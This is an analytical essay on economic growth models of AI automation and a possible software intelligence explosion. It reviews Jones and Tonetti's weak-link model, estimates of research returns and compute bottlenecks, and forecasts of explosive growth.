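Jones and Tonetti treat each industry as a long list of tasks. A firm can do each task with people or with machines, and it switches to machines when they become cheaper. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, since the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. This gives a simple equation for growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and extra capital don't explain:

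productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is −0.1% a year, capital's share is 0.35 and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give the actual productivity growth of 1.2% a year.

To fill in the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. They first had it list 100 to 150 tasks for an industry, all of which people could do in principle and which production needed both in 1950 and today. Then they had it estimate how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals, and averaged the results. The estimated automated share for private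 business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In computer manufacturing the rate was above 4%.

They also assume that, on average, firms first automate the tasks on which labour is most expensive. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to be good at things people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects. AI has recently progressed much further in programming and mathematics than in housework, which fits this pattern. If the assumption is right, the gap between machines and people is at least 3.6 points.

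Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had never taken on a new task, at least 87% of productivity growth would not have happened. Most growth came from moving machines into new work, because improving them at the work they already do has limited value. Faster looms, for example, add little once cloth is cheap.

The historical estimates depend heavily on the AI tool's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it turns negative. An estimate of how much of some factory task machines did in 1957 could easily be off by a factor of two, and the draft doesn't compare the tool's answers with those of human researchers (Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency). The estimate of automation's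 share of past growth has also changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts it at around half, while the March draft puts it at 87% for private business as a whole and 20% to 57% for individual industries.

### Automating research as well as production

Suppose that machines take over every task in making goods. Output then depends only on capital, Y = B × K, where B is the output from each unit of capital, and capital grows at the rate

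investment share × B − depreciation.

Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with capital worth 2.5 times annual output (so B, the annual output per unit of capital, is 0.4), an investment share of 20% and depreciation of 5% a year. With those values, a fully automated economy would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Full automation alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. For capital to grow by 30% a year with the same investment share, B would have to reach 1.75, which means a typical machine would produce output worth its own cost in seven months instead of two and a half years. Investing half of all output would lower the required B to 0.7.

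B can rise if somebody keeps having ideas for better machines. The usual equation for ideas is

growth in the stock of ideas per year = q × Rᵃ × Qᵇ,

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is research effort, q and a are positive constants, and b shows whether past ideas help or hinder new ones. If b is negative, new ideas get harder to find. When people do the research, R can't grow much faster than the population. When machines do it, R can grow as fast as output, which restores the feedback in Kremer's account of early history.

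In a chapter that much of the later work builds on, Aghion, Jones and Jones found that bottlenecks can hold growth down even with a lot of automation, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Davidson reached a similar conclusion in the 2021 report "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?", as did Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in a 2023 review of the arguments. Erdil and Besiroglu judged most of the objections they reviewed unlikely to be decisive, but thought that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. They were least sure about regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation.

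Growth can explode in these models despite weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Davidson and three economists have since built a model with bottlenecks in which growth still explodes, as long as machines take over tasks fast enough.

### A slow future and a fast one

Jones and Tonetti's own simulations contain the same loop. A single number, written Φ, measures its strength. It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises, through new ideas and the automation they allow, when output rises by 1%. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last and growth settles at

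Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ).

If Φ is above 1, growth explodes.

The model is run with two sets of numbers. In the slow case, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement over people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
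| Strength of the loop (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long run | 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

In the slow case, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed constant at 2%. With population growth of 1%, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of 0.95 × 1% / 0.05, or 19%, but the economy takes a very long time to reach it.

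The long-run figures assume that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow case, an economy heading for 0.5% growth looks the same for 75 years as one heading for an explosion, so economists could not use growth figures from the next few decades to distinguish the two.

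The fast simulation's date of "before 2060" depends on a 2020 start with growth already at 4.2% a year, far faster than the US economy has grown. The result is better understood as roughly 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve like computers. If that started in 2027, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

Jones and Tonetti marked the March draft as preliminary, and their projections have changed a little with each revision. In the slow case, the extra income in 2060 was 19% in January, 13% in March and 15% in the slides for a talk Jones gave in May. In the fast case, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% in March to 13% in May. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique from July, reports the same 13% from a newer draft in which σ is 0.2. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued another version in November with the same subtitle,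 "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion".

The slow case is also closer to the edge than its 2.5% suggests. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for Φ in terms of things one can measure:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth.

With σ at 0.3, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. If σ were 0.5, which some of the estimates allow, it would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. That would still take more than a century by another of their rough formulas, which gives the number of years as 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth). The same formula gives 23 years for the fast case. So a moderate error in σ could change whether growth explodes in this model, but an explosion within a few decades requires machines to take over tasks much faster than they have so far.

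### Low forecasts and how they have changed

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". The paper used Hulten's theorem, a standard result by which the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy affected times the average cost saving there. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for tasks worth 4.6% of output and cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

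Acemoglu's method, which applies Hulten's theorem, is sound for small changes, but his inputs came from studies of early chatbots. Within weeks, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. If AI cuts costs by 40% on tasks worth 30% of output, the gain is 12% over the decade, or a little over one point a year. That would be a historic boom but far short of explosive growth. Hulten's theorem can't produce an explosion because it takes the share of tasks and the cost saving as given and leaves out AI that speeds up research. Acemoglu's figure is best treated as a historical low forecast for 2023-era AI.

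Acemoglu is still sceptical, for other reasons. In posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

Other sceptical economists now name much higher figures. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. In their view double-digit growth needs five things at once:

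- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
- Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to make it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value.
- AI has to automate research and make technology advance explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. As machine-made goods get cheap, people may spend most of their money on things that machines can't supply, such as land or another person's attention. GDP growth would then mostly reflect the sectors where productivity rises slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is the weak-link argument applied to consumer spending.

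Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is forecasting growth of 4.7% a year, and someone who expects them to be ten times as rich is forecasting 16.6%. At 30% a year, they would be 51 times as rich. This check is useful against careless forecasts, but in 1700 it would also have rejected a correct forecast of the world's long acceleration in growth.

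### Signs of an approaching explosion

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed checking economic statistics for early signs of an explosion in growth. He reasoned that information technology can speed up growth across the whole economy only if it readily replaces other inputs. If it does, people will spend a growing share of their income on it as it gets cheaper, until the economy grows about as fast as computing does. Other signs would include faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Most of his tests came out negative. In the others, the trends were so slow that an explosion would still be many decades away.

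More recent figures are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, the kind of increase Nordhaus was looking for. The falling share of income that goes to computers is counterevidence. Both series end before AI companies' largest investments, so they provide little evidence about the past two years.

Nordhaus's tests could also miss an explosion, because a steady capital share is weaker evidence against one than it seems. In the main version of Jones and Tonetti's fast case, capital's share of income stays near 37% all the way to infinite income, because better machines lower the share about as much as the automation of new tasks raises it.

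The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked at financial markets instead. People who expect to be much richer soon would rather borrow and spend now than save, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. If enough investors held either belief, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. Long-term real rates were low in 2023, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

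A textbook formula for the real interest rate is

real rate = impatience + γ × expected growth,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth that everyone knows will be 30% gives 31%. No market has shown anything like 31%, so investors are clearly not sure of an explosion.

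Investors could still think an explosion quite possible. If they see a 10% chance of 30% annual growth over the next decade and otherwise expect 2%, then under the same assumptions the ten-year real rate rises by only about one point, from 3% to 4%. A bond is worth most to people in the futures where they stay relatively poor, so those futures mostly determine its price. Even a 50% chance raises the rate to only about 9%. Government borrowing or central bank policy could easily move the rate by one point, so low rates are good evidence against a widespread belief that an explosion is coming, but they don't rule out that investors give it a 10% chance. Investors can also be wrong, since few bond traders have special knowledge of AI research, and someone who does would have to tie up money for years to profit from it.

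### Whether tasks stay essential

Most criticism of the weak-link argument comes from people who accept its mathematics. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that the rest matter little for growth.

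That argument is fair for sport, which isn't an input to anything else, but less convincing for wiring, because data centres need electricians and a lack of them would limit output. The economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck helps to separate the two cases. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), work is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. If computing power is limited, people keep such work as long as automating it is very expensive. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. It is hard to think of such a task, which suggests that the dispute is about cost and timing.

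### Whether the past is a guide to σ and the rest

σ would still matter if machines did all the work, although Bayesian Investor also argues that it stops mattering once they do the essential work. Output would still depend on the task at which machines improve most slowly, perhaps building power plants, and σ would determine how much that task holds back the total. But machines that improve at their slowest task by 5% or 10% a year would limit growth much less than people who improve by 0.5%.

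Among other objections, Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model has one general stock of ideas improving every task, whereas real inventors can target whatever is limiting production. As a weak link becomes scarce, its price rises and so does the reward for automating it. But this was equally true in 1950 and 1980, and the resulting automation rate was still about 2% a year. The objection therefore also requires that AI make it easier to direct research at bottlenecks. That is plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal.

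Coey's point about ideas getting harder to find is stronger. Jones and Tonetti set b, the effect of past ideas on new ones, at −2, a value estimated from decades of human research. AI might make it easier to find and combine earlier work, which would raise b. If b were −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the slow case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, well above the threshold.

The model also treats people and machines as alternatives within each task. People who work with AI often do the same task better, and if that happened in the essential tasks, people could improve at them faster than 0.5% a year. The model also has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Research depends on the output of the whole economy, so AI can't improve itself any faster than the economy allows. Jones and Tonetti's results are not evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because they left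 that possibility out of the model. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

### How fast the last tasks fall

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, that share will halve in 41 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, it will halve in 17 years. If general-purpose AI and robots took over a quarter of the remaining human tasks each year, the share would halve in under two and a half years and fall to 1% of all tasks in about ten. No large sector in the data has automated tasks at close to that rate.

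Bayesian Investor expects something like this, arguing that AI systems can now transfer what they learn from one task to another, which earlier machines could not. Bayesian Investor predicts robots capable of general labour by about the end of the decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to when those robots will arrive. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether general-purpose AI has changed the rate.

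Jones responds with the example of self-driving cars, which finished a long desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. More than twenty years later, people still do most of the driving. Most of that time went on rare situations, safety and regulation, long after the cars could handle an ordinary road. This is only one technology, and engineers built the early systems without today's AI. Still, it shows that machines can do most of a job early while the rest takes decades.

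In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job, so cheaper readings make the rest of a radiologist's time more valuable. While AI can do only some tasks, wages and GDP would change little even if the remaining tasks were about to be automated, so these statistics would give little warning.

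## Whether AI research can feed on itself

Economists' growth models tie AI research to the output of the whole economy, but a software intelligence explosion would happen inside a single company. Researchers therefore model it using only research labour, software and a fixed stock of chips. Better software gives the company a larger automated workforce, but finding it uses up the easier ideas. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the remaining ideas being harder to find.

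### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of a company's AI software. If this year's algorithms need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled. The usual equation for its progress, which Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general, is

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here Ȧ is the rate at which A rises (dA/dt), L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the staff stays the same, A's growth rate is 24% lower once A has doubled.

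While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, the amount of labour is the computing power that runs them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Since C is fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Most writers express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

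r = λ/β.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is a different number.)

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling of A takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. The doublings take 6, 5.2, 4.5 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 46 months. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

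| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | the same | 15% longer |
| Ten doublings take | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Infinitely many take | 46 months | forever | forever |

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on the individual values of λ and β and on the pace at the moment of full automation. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last and the series sums to 90 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. In the first column of the table, the same tenfold increase takes 42 months.

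A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a large burst of progress either. In the last column, r is 0.67. If automation suddenly gave that company 100 times as much research labour, progress would at first run 100^0.4, or 6.3, times as fast. It would then slow with every doubling, but in the first year the company would still make as much progress as in almost four years at the old pace. That may be enough to count as an intelligence explosion.

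### Harder ideas and faster progress

Sceptics often cite "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, including Jones, compared the number of researchers in several fields with the progress made in each. In computer chips, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more researchers. Doubling the density of chips every two years came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

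This finding shows that β is above zero. It doesn't show that β is larger than λ, and chips are a good example of the difference. If A has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the extra researchers must have just made up for the harder ideas, which means that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort.

Over four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, so r for chip density is nearly 5. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti's value for the effect of past ideas on new ones corresponds to a β of 3, so r is at most a third. AI software could be anywhere in this range. It seems more like chip design than like the whole economy, but that is a judgement about which reference class fits.

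The same distinction applies to newer work on AI. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Nearly everyone who models the loop assumes this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The dispute is over how fast such gains run out compared with how fast the workforce grows.

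### Estimates of r for AI software

The most cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They took existing estimates of how quickly algorithms had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field. Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09).

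A count of papers misses a lot of what goes into AI research, including the computing power for experiments. So Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. OpenAI's yearly spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. As continuous growth rates these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Computing made up about two thirds of research spending, so it gets two thirds of the weight:

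r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

For the same field, then, r is 1.89 by one measure of effort and 0.96 by another.

Computer chess has better data because programs play one another and get ratings that researchers can follow year by year. An earlier study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for chess at 0.83, and Tadepalli, who collects the published figures, calculates a range of 0.53 to 1.12. The field with the best-documented progress therefore has one of the lowest estimates. Chess programs may not resemble language models much, but the low estimate is a reason not to treat 1.2 to 1.9 as settled.

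Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Ideas spread between fields, so language models depend on a technique that came largely from computer vision, and companies borrow from academic work. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, in which case counting it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. Progress is even harder to measure than effort. They had only one average growth rate for each field, so they assumed that efficiency had improved steadily, although models that reason step by step may have sped up the improvement. Some estimates of λ were above 1, which would mean that doubling the staff more than doubles the speed of progress. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

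Data could also limit the loop. If most past gains came from better training data, more programmers might not help much. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can produce some of their own data by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research has many such problems, because a computer can test whether a change makes a program faster, but it is much less clear that biology has many.

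The equation may fail for very large increases in research labour. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but full automation could multiply research labour a hundredfold in months. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, although they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

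### Whether experiments need more chips

All of these estimates come from years in which companies were buying chips at a tremendous rate. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, and researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run the AI systems that think of them. If research effort is a product of computing power and labour, with two thirds of the weight on computing, then doubling the labour alone raises effort by only 26%. The condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to

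r × (labour's share of research spending) > 1.

With labour's share at a third, r would have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill make this adjustment themselves by dividing their estimates by 3, which puts them all below the threshold of 1: 1.89 becomes 0.63, 1.26 becomes 0.42 and 0.96 becomes 0.32.

That adjustment assumes the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, σ, is exactly 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the condition for other values of σ.

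| σ between computing and labour | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share > 1 |
| Below 1 | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If ideas got easier to find as research went on, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. So if σ is below 1, a self-sustaining loop is implausible whatever the value of r.

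To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies bought much more of it for each employee, as we would expect if computing and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

But the models also grew much larger in those years, and a test on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company can afford at the scale of its largest model. By this measure, experiments got more expensive. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers are useless without extra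 experiments.

Neither figure is strong evidence. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, so the data offer little evidence of how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. However, adding the size of the largest model to the analysis changed the answer completely, when it should have made little difference if the first version of the model were right.

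The analysis correctly identifies the crux, which is whether researchers can learn what works at full scale from small experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements which help large models most also take the most computing power to find and validate. This suggests that computing power would be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve the method. If AI systems became steadily better at this, a fixed stock of chips would support a growing number of useful experiments, and the bottleneck would ease.

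Progress can also accelerate a great deal before a bottleneck limits it. In an example from Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, σ is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. The weak-link formula for the wider economy gives nearly the same limit if labour accounts for half of research spending. That limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 2^5, which is 32. If labour's share were a third, the limit would be 7.6. With a share of half and σ at 0.5, it would be only 2.

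At 30 times the present pace, a company would make two and a half years of progress in a month. If σ is slightly below 1, the loop can't sustain itself forever, but an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense could still happen. A σ close to zero would rule out the explosion too.

Experiments could settle some of this. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they improve their algorithms. But only a few companies can afford to check the results at full scale.

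### More workers or better ones

In the equation L = CA, better software increases the number of AI workers but not their intelligence. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. But the assumption can also lead to overestimates. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably change very little.

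Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, puts the objection in terms of people. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli's model separates two things that can improve:

- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
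- Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

A self-sustaining explosion needs both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets a smaller share of the automated workforce.

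Each condition has its own version of r. For efficiency, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For capability, r depends on how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. Nobody has a complete list of those tasks, so Tadepalli infers the rate from time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Removing the part of the trend that came from bigger training runs, and allowing for a σ of 0.61 between tasks, gives an r of 3.45 for capability.

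Both conditions hold on these central estimates, but the one for efficiency only barely does. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it follows from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove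 24%.

Researchers disagree more about that rate than about any other input. One study found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. Another retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, which leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year. If that study is right, much of the past progress in software depended on ever larger training runs and would be hard to repeat with a fixed stock of chips.

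Two features of the calculation make 49% look high. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu studied can't occur in it. Tadepalli also measures research effort by staff alone. With Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of staff and computing, which grew at a rate of 1.15, the efficiency figure would be 0.92/1.15, or 0.80, and the central estimate would fail.

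The capability figure has more room for error, but it is based on the assumption that AI research consists of tasks about as long as those in METR's tests. If very long tasks make up a larger share of real research, doubling the time horizon automates less of it. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, a doubling automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. That alone would lower the figure to about 1.4, which still passes.

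One omission works in the opposite direction. If AI became much better than any person at choosing what to study, this model would count that only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Some forecasts, including *AI 2027*, attribute much of the explosion to such judgement. The model also never reaches full automation, because it assumes that some share of tasks, however small, always needs a person.

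### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with L = CA, every path that outpaces exponential growth heads for infinity at a finite date, as in the 46-month example. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of equations in which A is raised to a power. Suppose instead that

Ȧ = A × log A.

The growth rate is then log A, which keeps rising, so A grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite in finite time. Something like this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as that number grew, because they could use one another's results.

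Growth of this kind is rare in equations that treat progress as continuous, but normal in equations where improvement comes in rounds. In the latter, A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite amount. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by an astronomical factor. If the first round lasts a year and each later round lasts half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years, and A reaches infinity by then even if every round adds the same small amount.

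In practice, generation times almost certainly can't shrink below some minimum. Ord gives examples of loops that take decades (inventing a new way to print chips), months (improving how the next model is trained) and seconds (an AI system rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions). The loops that take seconds change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so their gains probably run out soon unless the slower loops also keep producing improvements.

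In the example with r at 1.5, the doubling time falls from six months to three after five doublings. Suppose that rounds can't get shorter than three months, roughly the length of a long training run today, and that each round brings one doubling. AI efficiency would then rise 16-fold a year, compared with fourfold at the start. That is twice the original pace and well short of an explosion. To reach ten times the original pace, each three-month round would have to improve efficiency 32-fold. A round of research by millions of AI workers might achieve far more than one does now, but such large jumps need a separate argument.

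In one scenario that Ord finds plausible, an explosion has several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into much faster exponential growth, and it finally levels off as improvements run out. That might happen long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence, for example because neural networks can't do any better or because the training data lack some kinds of information.

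A few quantities could go to infinity without anything strange happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite simply because its success rate has reached 100%. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of task METR tests, but the system might still be poor at learning new skills.

Ord also proves that no finite stretch of data can show whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on what happens later. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would look like the start of a hyperbola, but if they kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would never become infinite. For most practical purposes, whether AI improves a thousandfold in the next three years matters more than whether it would become infinite in the fourth. Data on r and generation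 times are relevant to the first question.

### A loop five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) puts the loop much further from the threshold, estimating from the best current data that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

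The estimate uses a model by nine economists, two of whom introduce it in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They complain that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things, causing a lot of confusion. The contrast between Naam's estimate and Ho and Whitfill's looks like an example of this confusion. On a scale where a loop that exactly sustains itself has a strength of 1, Naam estimates 0.1 to 0.2, while Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are 1.2 to 1.9, about 6 to 19 times as high.

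The estimate that r is 1.2 to 1.9 and Naam's argument rest on different assumptions in three areas. First, the estimate describes a loop in which AI does all the research, whereas Naam works from present conditions. Smith's summary of Naam's case cites OpenAI data showing that AI automates only short pieces of the research process. Second, Naam expects faster progress to take exponentially more computing power and money, while r alone doesn't account for any shortage of chips. Third, Ho and Whitfill's model treats a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the workforce, but Naam thinks each gain in AI's abilities speeds up research by less than the one before.

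The first two assumptions are enough to explain a gap of this size. Dividing an r of 1.26 to 1.89 by three for the fixed stock of chips, as Ho and Whitfill do, gives 0.42 to 0.63. If people still do so much of the work that an improvement in AI adds only a third as much research labour as it would under full automation, the loop's strength falls to between 0.14 and 0.21. It would then have to be about 5 to 7 times stronger to reach 1. Someone can therefore accept Ho and Whitfill's figures for how quickly ideas run out and still agree with Naam about the loop as it is now.

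The share of research that AI does is the least stable of these assumptions. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Naam was also writing before METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. An estimate of the loop's present strength can go out of date within months, and it is weak evidence against a forecast about what happens after automation.

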